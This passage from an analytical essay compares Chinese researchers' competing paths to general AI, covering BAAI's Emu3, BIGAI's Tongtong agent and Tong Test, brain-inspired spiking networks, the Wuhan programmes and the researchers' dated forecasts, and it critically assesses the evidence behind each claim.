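Like Zhu, Huang believes that no finite set of measurements can capture intelligence. Zhu therefore withholds the word "general", but Huang is willing to use it based on what people can already test. His definition is closer to how we judge people, since we call someone versatile because of what they can do, without examining how their mind works. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how many tasks make up "a wide variety of tasks", so two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given model meets it.

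### The three paths Huang used to describe

Huang has at times put less weight on a single method. Hannas and colleagues reported in January 2025 that he named three paths to general AI: information models, which learn from big data using large amounts of computing power; embodied models, which learn by reinforcement learning; and brain emulation, which reproduces the workings of a biological brain. He called large language models "static emergence based on big data" and thought general AI depended on combining them with embodiment and brain-inspired AI. BAAI had a major stake in brain emulation.

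By early 2026 he was calling next-token prediction the only universal path that could handle every kind of data. He had come to include embodiment in that path, treating a robot's movements as one more kind of token. He spoke of the brain mainly as a comparison.

Huang came closest to explaining the change when he said of people who want a theory before they build anything, "I used to think that way myself". He said he had eventually freed himself from the idea, but not what freed him. The remark explains why he stopped waiting for a theory, but it explains less well why he stopped treating embodiment as a separate path, since a robot that learns by trial and error doesn't need a theory of intelligence either. Emu3 may have influenced him more on that point. BAAI finished the work behind the *Nature* paper in 2024, and a version of the model did well on robot tasks. That is a good reason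 to change his mind, though he also chairs BAAI, which made the model.

He still holds part of his earlier view. He used to say that static data was not enough and that a system must take in input from several senses in real time. In June 2026 he told Zhidongxi that data collection would move from stored records to live streams, and that wearable sensors and brain-computer interfaces would become the most important sources of training data for robots.

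He also distinguished a true world model from the vision-language-action systems that many robotics firms use. He described those systems as three models joined together, whereas a world model would perceive, think and predict movements within one network. He does not object to firms using the joined systems for a specific job such as carrying goods, but he argues that they will not produce a robot that can cope anywhere.

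BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, told the institute's June conference that moving from predicting tokens to predicting states is a major paradigm shift, as 贾 reported in *智源研究院院长王仲远：AI正从“预测Token”迈向“预测状态”* (2026). If the model writes a state of the world, such as a cup's position and speed, as tokens and predicts the next token, this is Huang's method with better data. It would be a different method only if the model had to represent and predict states in some other way.

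### What Tang, Zhang and Zhou would add

Tang Jie has as much reason as anyone to defend large models. He is a professor at Tsinghua University, a leading figure at BAAI and the founder of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. In January 2026 he told a Beijing summit that his laboratory had been doing well in 2019 with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things, but stopped that work to concentrate on large models. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has an English version of his speech.

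But in a letter to Zhipu's staff that same month, which 21st Century Business Herald published, Tang wrote that nobody, including Zhipu, could define AGI exactly or give a technical path to it. Huang announced at about the same time that the path had been found, so newer results don't explain their disagreement.

Tang planned further scaling for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5. He also wanted a new model architecture, reinforcement learning that generalizes better to new tasks, and continual learning. A large model normally stops learning when its training ends, so a mistake that a user corrects in one conversation will recur in the next unless another program has saved a note. Training the model again on new material can damage what it learned before, a fault called catastrophic forgetting. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, lists catastrophic forgetting among the major flaws of large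 language models, according to Hannas and colleagues.

Continual learning would matter a great deal for general AI. Even a clever employee would be of limited use if she forgot each day's work overnight. But at the January summit, Yao Shunyu, a researcher at the technology company Tencent who used to work at OpenAI, said that people do not know how to do continual learning or whether it can be done.

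Tang sounded more certain by July. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* describes a memo in which he wrote that the route upwards was clear and that AGI would come after the current move from perception to understanding and reasoning. The memo sets out work on long tasks, agents that cooperate and check one another's code, safety constraints that grow with a model's abilities, and "fully self training", in which AI systems produce new knowledge by playing against each other.

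Self-play is the most ambitious item. It worked for the game of Go because the rules determine who has won. When two AI systems argue about history or medicine, no such rules settle who is right, and the systems might just become better at persuading each other. Tang's plans for his company do not include giving models bodies, although he had earlier said that human-level AI would require models to be "embodied in the world", and may still think so.

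Zhang Yaqin, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, gave a longer list in his essay *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024). He called tokens and scaling the core elements of large models, which he expected to lead to general AI. He also wanted world models, memory, agents, reinforcement learning and a hundredfold gain in efficiency, because existing algorithms use far more energy than a brain. He thought new techniques might displace transformers and autoregressive prediction within five years, which conflicts with Huang's view that those two are the foundation.

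Zhang's most distinctive proposal is to combine probabilistic systems with deterministic ones. A large model gives probable answers, while a deterministic program follows rules and gives the same answer every time. In a self-driving car, a learned model might classify the shape ahead as a child or a plastic bag, and a fixed rule might keep the car slow enough to stop in time. Hannas and colleagues quote him as wanting to combine large models with known physical principles or with knowledge graphs, the field Tang had left.

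Rules of this kind are easy to check, which is an advantage in a car. But somebody has to write them, and a general system will meet situations that nobody wrote rules for. Huang sees the same difficulty in the AI of the decades before 2018. Zhang's list is also so broad that most kinds of progress would seem to confirm it. Developers of large models have since taken up agents and reinforcement learning on a large scale, so those two items no longer separate him from people who favour scaling. The essay dates from June 2024, and his views may have changed after two years of new models.

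Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory has a more developed theory. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, argue that improving every ability at once is too slow. They propose to aim first for a "specialized generalist", a system that

- beats at least 90% of human experts in at least one specialised field, and
- does at least as well as an unskilled person at almost everything else.

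AlphaGo, the Go program, met only the first condition, and the chatbots of 2024 roughly met the second. A system that met both would be immediately useful in a field such as medicine, and its expert work there would produce good feedback for further training. Developers would then add more fields. At the middle stage, the system would master about 20% of skills, which the authors think would cover nearly 80% of typical situations.

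The feedback argument is attractive, but its figures are not evidence. They come from the 80/20 rule, a rough pattern found in such things as the distribution of wealth, and the authors give no reason to expect skills to follow it. They also say the route would be cheaper and faster than ordinary scaling, but offer no experiment that compares the two. Expertise in one field may also fail to spread to others, as AlphaGo's skill at Go gave it no ability in medicine.

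Their technical plan is based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A learner driver thinks about every gear change, but after enough practice she does it without thinking. In the same way, a large model could search through many possible solutions to a problem and keep the good ones, and developers could then train a smaller, faster model on them. In July 2024, Zhang and colleagues called larger searches a promising way to improve slow thinking. That was good judgement, because later that year OpenAI released o1, which uses extra computation to reason before it answers. A large part of their proposed addition is therefore now mainstream.

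Zhou still wants to combine general and specialised models. In July 2026 he told the Shanghai news outlet The Paper that firms should join a general model to their own private abilities, like a boat that rises with the water but keeps its own steering. But his main argument is now about scientific research. He told National Business Daily that the share of AI-written code that was usable had risen from under 5% to over 88% in a year and a half, while AI systems completed only about 3% of real research tasks from start to finish. In another test, he said, the best model could not reproduce the result of a single *Nature*-level paper even with all the references and data.

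His explanation is that code gives quick feedback, because a program either runs or doesn't, while an experiment may take months and will probably fail. *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲* (谢, 2026) reports the three changes he thinks models need. They should learn from interaction with the world as well as from stored data, keep reasoning through long tasks without frequent feedback, and make use of failure, since about 90% of research fails.

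The 3% figure alone doesn't show that models lack some essential human ability, because it may reflect errors that compound across steps. If a research task has ten steps and a system gets each one right 70% of the time, it will finish the whole task about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it would finish 35% of the time. Zhou's better evidence is that the figure hardly changed for 18 months while models improved at other things. He has an interest in the contrast, since his laboratory launched a platform for scientific discovery in the same speech.

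By September he had a possible counterexample. At a Shanghai forum he said that ten thousand AI agents had worked for 88 hours and produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not yet confirmed the proof. 上海科技's *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革* (2026) carries the speech. If the proof holds, AI can do some research of the highest order, which would count against a general claim that models are poor at research. It would still fit his account of feedback, because a computer can often check the steps of a proof.

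In the same speech Zhou said there was growing recognition that language models alone are far from enough, and that his programme, "AGI for Science", does not depend on whether AI ever becomes general. That is a considerable retreat from the 2024 paper, which offered specialised generalists as a quicker way to AGI. *通用人工智能是发展AI的主要方向吗?*, a Chinese journal article from August 2026, goes further, arguing that the main aim should be trustworthy, usable AI with clear limits, and that general AI in data centres should develop alongside specialised systems.

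### Copying the brain

China's AI programme is brain-inspired in a stronger sense than ordinary neural networks, which took their name and first idea from biology. According to Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, its researchers look for mathematical descriptions of what the brain does and build models to match. They study the brain because it easily does many things, with few resources, that machine learning could not do at the time, including planning, imagining and learning throughout life.

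One way to match the brain more closely is a spiking neural network. In an ordinary network, each unit passes a number such as 0.73 to the next units. A biological neuron is silent most of the time and occasionally sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The units of a spiking network do the same, so the timing of the pulses can carry information. A simple version works like this:

V(t) = λV(t − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ(t)

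V is the charge a unit has built up, and λ is the fraction of it that remains from one moment to the next. For each input i, sᵢ is 1 if that input has just sent a spike and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the strength of the connection. When V reaches a threshold, the unit sends its own spike and V returns to zero.

With a threshold of 1, a λ of 0.5 and one input of strength 0.7, a single spike brings the charge to 0.7, which is too low for the unit to fire. If another spike arrives at the next moment, the charge is 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, and the unit fires. If it arrives one moment later than that, the charge reaches only 0.875 and the unit doesn't fire. The unit therefore responds to spikes that come close together. A silent unit also requires little computation, so a chip designed for spikes can save a lot of energy.

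Brain-inspired researchers also want to change how networks learn. Developers train large models by backpropagation. The procedure measures the error in the output and works backwards through the network, calculating how much each connection contributed to it. Most neuroscientists doubt that brains do exactly this, because a real connection seems to change mainly in response to what happens near it. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a well-known local rule. If Δt is the time from the input's spike to the receiving neuron's spike, the strength of the connection changes by

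Δw = A₊e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

An input's connection to a neuron strengthens if the input fires just before the neuron and weakens if it fires just after. A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart in time.

Xu Bo, who directed the Academy's Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming, who directed its brain science centre in Shanghai, argued for rules of this kind. According to Hannas and colleagues, their view is that artificial networks grow by adding more neurons, layers and connections, but lack the brain's many types of neuron, its selective wiring and its division into modules. Better rules might improve backpropagation or even replace it. Their candidates include spike timing, chemical signals that alter how easily a connection changes, and separate rules for short-term and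 long-term memory.

The memory rules are the most promising part of their case because they address catastrophic forgetting, the problem on Tang's list. A person can learn a new telephone number without forgetting how to walk, so the brain must have some way to protect old knowledge while it stores new knowledge. If researchers found out how it does this, they might be able to do the same in large models.

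Xu and Pu thought embodiment and interaction with the environment would help large models grow towards general AI, which puts them closer to Tang than to Zhu. Xu had also called "autonomous evolution" the bridge from weak AI to general AI, a remark that Hannas and Chang quote. So by 2021 he was already hoping for systems that keep developing by themselves, and such systems would not have to use spikes. All these statements predate the models of 2026, and either man may have changed his views since.

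Zeng Yi makes the much stronger claim that people can achieve truly meaningful and beneficial AI "only by mirroring the structure of the human brain", its mechanisms and the laws of natural evolution, as quoted by Hannas and colleagues. He directs a brain-inspired intelligence laboratory at the Institute of Automation and has been building a general AI platform from spiking networks. He still held at least the general view in a November 2025 lecture at Peking University. Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* reports his opinion that current AI processes information without real understanding and that AI paintings are combinations of statistical patterns. He told the students to think big but act small, for example by simulating a single neuron as the first step toward an AI with emotions.

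Spiking networks also learn statistical patterns, which is a problem for this argument. The spike-timing rule above strengthens a connection when one event tends to come just before another, which is a correlation. If large models cannot understand anything because they learn from correlations, changing the type of neuron will not be enough to fix that. Zeng could reply that understanding comes from the brain's overall structure, not its learning rule, but a defender of large models could say the same about a transformer's structure.

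Making a machine resemble a human brain would not make it beneficial either, since humans have started every war in history. Zeng would need to identify which features of the brain make people kind and show that engineers could copy those without the rest.

Choosing which features to copy is a problem for the whole approach. A brain has blood vessels, chemical signals, many kinds of cell and very complicated wiring, and some of this presumably has nothing to do with intelligence. Copying everything is far beyond present science. To copy only the features that matter, researchers need a theory of which ones those are, but Huang's method does not require one.

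The results so far also favour Huang. None of the leading general models is a spiking network. Researchers often train spiking networks with a modified form of backpropagation, because it has been hard to make local rules alone work on difficult tasks. The brain's low energy use remains a good reason to study it, but a machine could be general without being energy-efficient.

### Where they conflict

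Huang and Zeng contradict each other. If the path that engineers have followed since 2018 leads to general AI, Zeng is wrong that only a copy of the brain's structure can achieve it. Zhang Yaqin's view also conflicts with Huang's confidence in transformers, but less sharply. Zhang thought something else might soon replace them, but he expected the successors to be large models too.

The others differ less than their vocabulary suggests. Huang, Tang, Zhou, Xu and Pu have all said that AI needs to learn from the world, not only from existing text. Huang thinks the present training method can do this if it is given live data from cameras, sensors and experiments. Tang wants a new way of learning, Zhou wants models to learn from failed experiments, and Xu and Pu would look for new learning rules in the brain.

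Continual learning would be a good test of these positions. Suppose a robot worked in people's homes for a year and learned new jobs without losing its old skills. If it did this with an ordinary transformer and next-token prediction, Huang's position would look very strong. If it needed a different architecture, Tang and Zhang would have the better claim. If the decisive part was a learning rule taken from neuroscience, Xu and Pu would have the better claim.

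It might still be unclear whether Huang or Tang was right. Engineers could change the transformer a little each year, adding a memory or a new training rule, until little of the 2018 design was left. The two could then disagree about whether engineers had followed Huang's path to the end or found a new one, as Tang would say.

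## What the institutes have built and how they tested it

BIGAI has built Tongtong, a simulated child, and BAAI has built the Emu3 model, each to support its own view of general AI. BIGAI relies mostly on a test it designed itself, while BAAI compared Emu3 with other developers' models. In Wuhan, the Institute of Automation and several partners are deploying AI across the whole city.

### How Tongtong works

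BIGAI demonstrated Tongtong publicly in April 2024. The Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024) quotes Zhu as saying that the agent understands what people say and intend, and offers help when they are busy.

The agent acts inside TongSim, a simulator that works out what happens when something falls, spills or gets in the way. An item from a questionnaire that BIGAI's researchers later gave to parents makes a good example. You are carrying a pile of books to the bookcase, and there is a puddle on the floor that you can't see. Will your child warn you? From BIGAI's descriptions of its design, Tongtong would deal with this in roughly five steps:

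1. The simulator supplies the scene, with the puddle, the person and the books.
2. The agent estimates what the person wants and knows. Here, you want to reach the bookcase and don't know about the water.
3. It checks the scene against its values (V). If it values other people's safety, a likely fall is something to prevent, and preventing it becomes the task.
4. It uses its knowledge of physical and social rules (U) to find a way. Shouting is quicker than fetching a mop.
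5. It acts, the simulator works out the result, and the cycle starts again.

The third step is the one Zhu cares about most, because nobody gave the agent the task.

How much of this the agent learned matters a great deal. BIGAI says in its brochure that Tongtong combines neural networks, probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic. Neural networks learn from data, but engineers usually write symbolic rules by hand. BIGAI has also developed TongOS, an operating system whose basic concepts include intentions, values and tasks, and TongPL, a programming language for building agents. Peng and colleagues say that designers can define values in advance, for example by giving human safety a high value, or adjust them through feedback from people.

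An observer who watches Tongtong warn someone about slipping on water in one demonstration can't tell whether a programmer wrote a rule for that hazard or the agent worked it out from a few simulated falls. Working it out would be much more impressive, because a rule would show only that the programmer had anticipated the hazard. BIGAI says in the brochure that Tongtong beats large models at learning efficiently, acting on its own and being interpretable, but the brochure gives no measurements to support this.

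### Version 3.0

BIGAI released Tongtong 3.0 on 29 March 2026, after what Zhu called three years of iteration. 何 (2026) covered the launch in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The agent now trains in an "AI town" with more than a hundred detailed indoor scenes and a city-sized outdoor area. BIGAI's engineers also changed how it learns. A main process sends learning tasks to separate modules, and the agent can use a search engine, read books and watch videos.

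That last ability makes it harder to say how little data Tongtong needs, because an agent that searches the web, like a child who reads a book, uses knowledge that other people gathered. To show that version 3.0 still meets Zhu's standard of small data and big tasks, BIGAI would have to count what the agent reads and watches, as well as the data used to train any ready-made model inside it. If a large language model supplied Tongtong's conversation, for example, BIGAI would have to include that model's training text.

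BIGAI's staff also told 何 that the new version holds consistent values through long conversations and steers them according to its own personality. Wu Yu, an engineer at the institute, said that it shows its whole reasoning process and that this fundamentally avoids the "hallucinations", or confident false statements, of large models. Showing the reasoning helps people find mistakes but doesn't prevent them, because an agent can reason correctly from a false belief, such as that the puddle is a shadow.

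### How the Tong Test gives an agent a level

The Tong Test has five levels for each ability and for values. Peng and colleagues set the levels by combining infant development milestones, AI experts' judgement and the order in which AI has acquired its abilities.

They then break each task down into the levels it requires. Cleaning a table might need vision at level 2, movement at level 3, reasoning at level 3 and values at level 2. An agent's level in a dimension d is the highest that any task it completed required:

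level(d) = max {ℓ : the agent completed a task that needs level ℓ in d}

The final result is six scores, one each for vision, language, reasoning, movement, learning and values. An agent with scores of (3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1) would see, reason and move fairly well but show only the most basic values. This is more informative than a single score because it shows where an agent is weak.

If testers take the highest level, an agent that stacks blocks once in twenty attempts, by luck, could get the same level as one that does it every time, unless they also require a minimum success rate. Failures are also hard to interpret, because an agent that doesn't clean the table may have failed to see the crumbs, failed to hold the cloth or assigned no value to cleaning.

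The platform produces new tasks by representing a scene as a set of objects with changeable properties, such as how full a cup is, and then picking new combinations. Even 20 objects that could each be in any of 10 places allow 10²⁰ arrangements. The kinds of task still depend on the designers, though. If they don't include a stove, for example, the platform can't test whether an agent turns off the gas.

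Peng and colleagues proposed all of this in 2024 without giving scores for Tongtong or any other agent.

### "A child of five or six"

何 reports that Tongtong 3.0 has the mental level of a child of five or six. BIGAI says the same in its brochure, adding that the agent reached this level after a large number of comparison tests. The judgement is the institute's own, and BIGAI doesn't say in the brochure who the children were, which tasks they did or how Tongtong scored.

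The nearest thing to a published standard is a paper that Zhu co-wrote in a Chinese psychology journal. *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 124 things that young children do, such as warning someone about a puddle. The team paid parents of children aged three to six to rate their own child on each, from −2 (can't do it at all) to 2 (can do it completely), and 333 of the 343 parents gave usable answers. An average above 0 for an age group meant that children had some ability, and above 1 meant that they had basically mastered it.

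The researchers then looked for behaviours that improve quickly at a particular age. Finding patterns and building with blocks improved most between ages four and five, and guessing numbers and understanding intentions improved most between five and six. An agent that can do what children learn at five but not what they learn at six has an "age" of about five.

Parents see their children every day, so asking them is a reasonable way to get rough information with little effort. But they may rate their children too generously, and the researchers recommend observing children directly in future studies. The standard also does not distinguish well between ages. Age group accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores, although much of the rest probably reflects some behaviours being much harder than others.

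The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. The researchers removed tasks that suit machines too well, such as counting to ten, memorising and calculating, because success at them would not reveal a machine's stage of development. That makes sense if the aim is to find what machines lack, but the result is then no longer an overall mental age. A system that calculates as well as an adult but stacks blocks no better than a toddler has no single mental age, and leaving out the calculation makes it look younger.

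The researchers chose eight household activities from the remaining tasks and built them in Unreal Engine 5, software for making video games. The simulated home has wardrobes and fridges that open, and characters such as grandparents and couriers. The researchers tested four models from 2024 and early 2025, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance, ten times on each activity. Some of the models scored above 50 out of 100 at packing a suitcase, about as well as six-year-olds. They scored around 30 on several other activities, and less on building with blocks, doing jigsaws and cleaning a room.

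Tongtong wasn't one of the four. The children's marks came mainly from their parents' opinions of how they behave at home, while researchers watched the models in a simulated home and marked them by hand.

BIGAI's team had also tested 17 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on eight activities of the same kinds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, found that the best average, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 24.53 out of 100. Tongtong was missing from this study too. Set side by side, the two studies disagree surprisingly often:

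| Activity | Best of 17 models (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Four models (Peng, He and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a suitcase | 12.38 | some above 50 |
| Choosing a gift | 69.06 | around 30 |
| Working out what buttons do | 5.00 | around 30 |
| Setting or tidying a table | 28.68 | around 30 |
| Building with blocks | 12.50 | below the activities above |

The same group ran both studies, but packing was one of the hardest activities in the larger study and the easiest in the other. The larger study used newer models, which should not have been worse at packing, so the tasks or the marking probably differed. That would mean that scores from this platform, and any "age" worked out from them, depend heavily on details the testers choose.

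Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave each model three joined camera views, a list of the objects in the room and a set of permitted actions, such as walking to an object and picking it up. They deliberately left out memory systems and other tools that developers normally add when they build an agent, and they accept that this may have lowered the scores. Leading developers have also since replaced all the models tested, so the scores are poor evidence of what large models could do in a simulated home in late 2026.

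No group outside BIGAI and its partner universities appears to have published a test of Tongtong's mental age. BIGAI itself runs the *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, a website that ranks the five best models on basic household tasks. Peng, He and colleagues write that no agent yet has all the abilities of the general stage, which they define as roughly those of a child from birth to six. Tongtong may well match a five-year-old at some things, but the claim that it has a five-year-old's mind goes further than BIGAI's own researchers did in print.

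### Tidying a room without being told

One task in the 17-model study is to tidy a room without instructions. Suppose there are ten things on the floor: two cups, three books, four toys and a half-finished jigsaw that the agent's brother plans to go back to.

To do well, the agent has to notice the mess, decide to tidy up, work out where each thing belongs, carry it there and stop. It should also leave the jigsaw alone. BIGAI prefers such tasks to single-skill tests because they require what the Tong Test calls vision, reasoning, movement and values, all at once.

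Zhang, Wang and colleagues score tidying by dividing the number of things put away correctly by the number that needed putting away, which is nine here. An agent that puts away all nine gets 9/9 whether it leaves the jigsaw alone or sweeps it into a box, because the formula doesn't deduct points for damage. A full score therefore would not show that the agent had thought about its brother.

Full marks wouldn't show that it could recognise a cup either, because the program gives it a list of each object's name, colour and position. And they wouldn't show that it wanted a tidy room, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a timer also starts work without being asked.

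A tester could learn much more by varying the scene. In one room, the grandfather is asleep next to the toys, and the agent should wait. In another, the toys are in a row because the brother is playing shop. An agent with a fixed habit of tidying would fail in both rooms, while one that understood why people tidy might pass without being prepared for either.

Tongtong's design would allow an even better experiment. Its values are supposed to be explicit, so BIGAI could lower the value of tidiness, raise the value of other people's comfort and predict which rooms the agent would then leave alone. If the predictions held in rooms that outsiders had designed, that would be good evidence that values drive the agent's behaviour, which is the central claim of Zhu's theory. This would be hard to do with a large model, because nobody knows exactly where in the network its preferences are. Success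 would show good judgement only in simulated homes, and BIGAI would need separate tests to find out whether the agent could look after a real house or learn to run a shop.

### Emu3 and the conversion of everything into tokens

BAAI's Emu3, a model with no body or explicit values, tests the narrower idea that one training method can handle every kind of data. Text is easy to split into tokens because it consists of separate words and letters, but pictures and movements are harder because colours and positions vary smoothly.

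The usual solution for pictures is a codebook, a numbered list of typical visual patterns. A first network turns each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers, z. The program then finds the codebook entry e that is closest to it and keeps only that entry's number:

token = the k for which ‖z − eₖ‖ is smallest

If a picture is 512 by 512 pixels and each token stands for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, the picture becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. With a codebook of 32,768 entries, each token takes 15 bits to store, so the whole picture takes about 7.7 kilobytes, roughly a hundredth of the original 786. But details that no pattern in the codebook captures, such as small print on a medicine bottle, may be lost before the picture reaches the main model.

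Video works in the same way, except that a token can also cover several frames, because consecutive frames are usually very similar. Engineers can convert a robot's movements into tokens by dividing a range of motion into steps. If a hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right and the range is divided into 256 steps, numbered from the left, then moving 3 centimetres to the right is step 166. A few such numbers describe a whole movement of the arm.

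After that, BAAI needs only one transformer, and the order of the tokens determines which task it learns. If a description comes before picture tokens, the model learns to draw. If a picture comes before a question, it learns to answer questions about pictures. If an instruction and a camera view come before movement tokens, it learns to control a robot.

BAAI's team compared Emu3 with systems built for one kind of task, such as SDXL, a diffusion-based image generator, and LLaVA-1.6, which answers questions about images by joining a separate vision network to a language model. In the preprint *Emu3* (2024), the team said that its model outperformed existing systems of both kinds. When *Nature* published the work in February 2026, its editors claimed only that Emu3 roughly matched them.

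The more modest claim is still important. Diffusion models dominated image generation before Emu3, so researchers had good reason to think that next-token prediction was a poor way to make pictures. But SDXL dates from 2023 and LLaVA-1.6 from early 2024, so both were old by the time *Nature* published the paper. Matching them does not show that Emu3 can match the best specialised systems of 2026.

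BAAI also tested a version of the model on CALVIN, a set of robot tasks in which a simulated arm follows written instructions at a table with blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and lights. The usual test gives the arm five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before its first failure, so even a small error rate lowers the score a lot. A high score therefore shows that a model can reliably turn words and camera images into movements. Because the table and the types of task stay much the same, the test doesn't measure how well the model would work in a kitchen.

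### Emu3.5

BAAI released its next version in October 2025. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Emu3.5* that they trained it on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly from successive frames of internet videos and transcripts of their speech. They describe it as a world model that predicts the next state of what it is shown, but the main training method is still next-token prediction.

Video should teach a model some physics. In thousands of clips, a glass that tips over spills its contents, and a model has to get this right to predict the frames well. But it can do so without understanding why the contents spill, and it can't tip a glass over to see what happens. Watching a video is also easier than acting, because the person holding the camera has already chosen what to look at.

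Two changes to Emu3.5 complicate the claim that next-token prediction is enough. The team trained the model further with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and its pictures. It also added a technique that BAAI's *Emu3.5* model page calls Discrete Diffusion Adaptation, which saves time by letting the model predict many parts of a picture in parallel instead of one token after another. Huang dismisses diffusion as a path to general AI, but his own institute borrowed an idea from it. It may have done so only for speed, but BAAI's engineers evidently found that predicting one token at a time was too slow for pictures.

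Emu3 and its successor make a good case that different kinds of data can share one format and one training objective. That removes an objection to Huang's view, because a method that failed on pictures could not be universal. But a shared format doesn't mean that knowledge passes from one kind of data to another. BAAI released separate versions of Emu3 for making pictures and for answering questions about them, so it was partly specialised by the time people used it. To test whether knowledge transfers, BAAI could train one model on text and video and a second on the same text alone, then ask both written questions about falling glasses. If the first did much better, it would have learned something from video that it could use in words.

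Neither model sets its own goals, and the benchmarks don't test for that. Someone who accepts Zhu's definition can therefore agree with every number in the *Nature* paper and still deny that Emu3 is a step towards general AI. Even under Huang's looser definition, it would still matter how well Emu3 does tasks it wasn't trained for.

### Wuhan

Hannas and colleagues, who are American analysts, describe Wuhan's two programmes together as an alternative route to general AI. This is their interpretation, and it may differ from what the Chinese participants said.

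In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and Wuhan's East Lake development zone announced a general AI platform for the city. Hannas and colleagues translate its aim as "autonomously controllable AGI". The Chinese phrase, 自主可控, normally means that China controls a technology without depending on foreigners, so it does not refer to an AI that acts autonomously. The platform offers businesses a large model called Zidong Taichu, which handles several kinds of data. According to the provincial government, by September 2024 the computing centre that runs it served 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 applications. The Institute of Automation's centre for the model says it wants to build an "evolvable" system for open and complex environments.

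The second programme belongs to an institute that Peking University set up in Wuhan in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute is building a large social simulator, a virtual society in which many AI agents interact. Wu Zhiqiang, the institute's executive director, said in 2024 that the simulator would model the physical world and complex social systems and become a tool for governing society. Zhu said its uses would include early warnings and monitoring how people move through a city. A September 2025 feature in *Science*, which the institute reprinted, describes a virtual copy of 200 square miles of Wuhan, with simulated households and businesses, meant to improve city planning and emergency services.

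Hannas and colleagues also think the developers expect AI to become general by working in the city and learning from it. They think the rise of BIGAI and Zhu's influence "almost certainly" turned a project for industry into a plan to govern the whole city, and they expect Beijing to extend the system to the rest of China if it works.

The first conclusion fits the word "evolvable" and Zhu's general theory, but the statements Hannas and colleagues quote are mostly about services for companies and tools for officials. A model that serves 300 companies learns from that work only if somebody collects the results and uses them to retrain it. The second conclusion rests largely on timing, since BIGAI grew during the same years. For the third, the Institute of Automation's partner in Wuhan has a slogan about serving the whole country from a base in the city, but that doesn't establish that the government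 has such a plan. Hannas and colleagues also cite a 2025 funding guide from China's national science foundation as confirmation that the state backs the simulator, but the passage they quote calls for research on realistic simulations with many agents and doesn't mention Wuhan.

Their reading may still be right. The central idea would be easy to test with two copies of the same model. Engineers would put one to work in Wuhan for a year and retrain it on data from that work, and give the other the same amount of extra training on ordinary data. If the first then did better than the second at unfamiliar tasks unrelated to its work in the city, the deployment would have made it more general. If it only got better at inspecting Wuhan's factories, the programme would be useful to industry but would not be a route to general AI.

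### What a test, a benchmark study and a deployment can prove

A test that an institute designs for itself can show clearly what the institute means by success. A failure by the institute's own system can also be convincing, because the institute has no reason to design a test that makes its system look bad. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the designers chose the tasks, the marking and the equipment, and could keep adjusting all three while they built the system. BIGAI's evidence is the least persuasive combination, because it consists of results for other developers' models and a claim about its own.

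Peer review doesn't solve this. Peng, He and colleagues also published in an academic journal, whose reviewers would have judged whether the method was sensible without rerunning the models. The Emu3 study is stronger because outsiders had built the rival models and robot tasks before BAAI used them, though BAAI still chose the comparisons. BAAI has also put its models online, so sceptics can repeat the tests. These tests can establish fairly firmly how well Emu3 makes pictures or controls a simulated arm, but not that these skills add up to general intelligence, which no benchmark of either skill was meant to measure.

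Unlike both kinds of test, a deployment puts a system in situations that its designers did not choose. But the published figures are usually of little help. BIGAI's brochure says that an agent in a Beijing hospital gives health and safety warnings with 95% accuracy. If nothing goes wrong in 95% of the periods it monitors, a system that never gives a warning would be just as accurate. Staff may also quietly correct a system's mistakes, and a company may sign up because the city government wants it to, so the number of users is better evidence of official support than of ability. A record of what the system got wrong, how often people stepped in and how it handled unfamiliar jobs would be far more useful.

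BIGAI could run a better test of Tongtong than any of these. Its platform already lets people enter the simulated home with a virtual-reality headset and do the same tasks as the machines. Six-year-olds, Tongtong and a leading large-model agent could all tidy the same rooms. Outsiders would choose the rooms and mark the results without knowing who had tidied each one.

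## Dated forecasts and surveys of Chinese researchers

Zhang Yaqin, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, thinks true general AI is still a long way off and may take ten or even twenty years. The institute published this estimate in an undated summary of his views. He probably gave it in 2024, because he mentions attending an AI safety meeting in Beijing "this year", after one in Britain in October 2023. If so, his range runs from about 2034 to 2044.

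Zhang doesn't define "true" general AI. He explains that engineers used to have to build a separate model for each job because AI lacked common sense, and that AI becomes more general as its common sense improves. In his June 2024 essay he also looked forward to a merger of information, physical and biological intelligence, the last of which involves connecting AI to brains and living bodies. Twenty years is an ambitious estimate if general AI has to include all of that, though even ten looks slow if a versatile chatbot would be enough.

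In the same summary he is less cautious about robots, which he expects to outnumber people within ten years. That would take about 800 million new robots a year, unless he counts very simple machines. So he seems to regard general AI as a much harder problem than making useful robots common.

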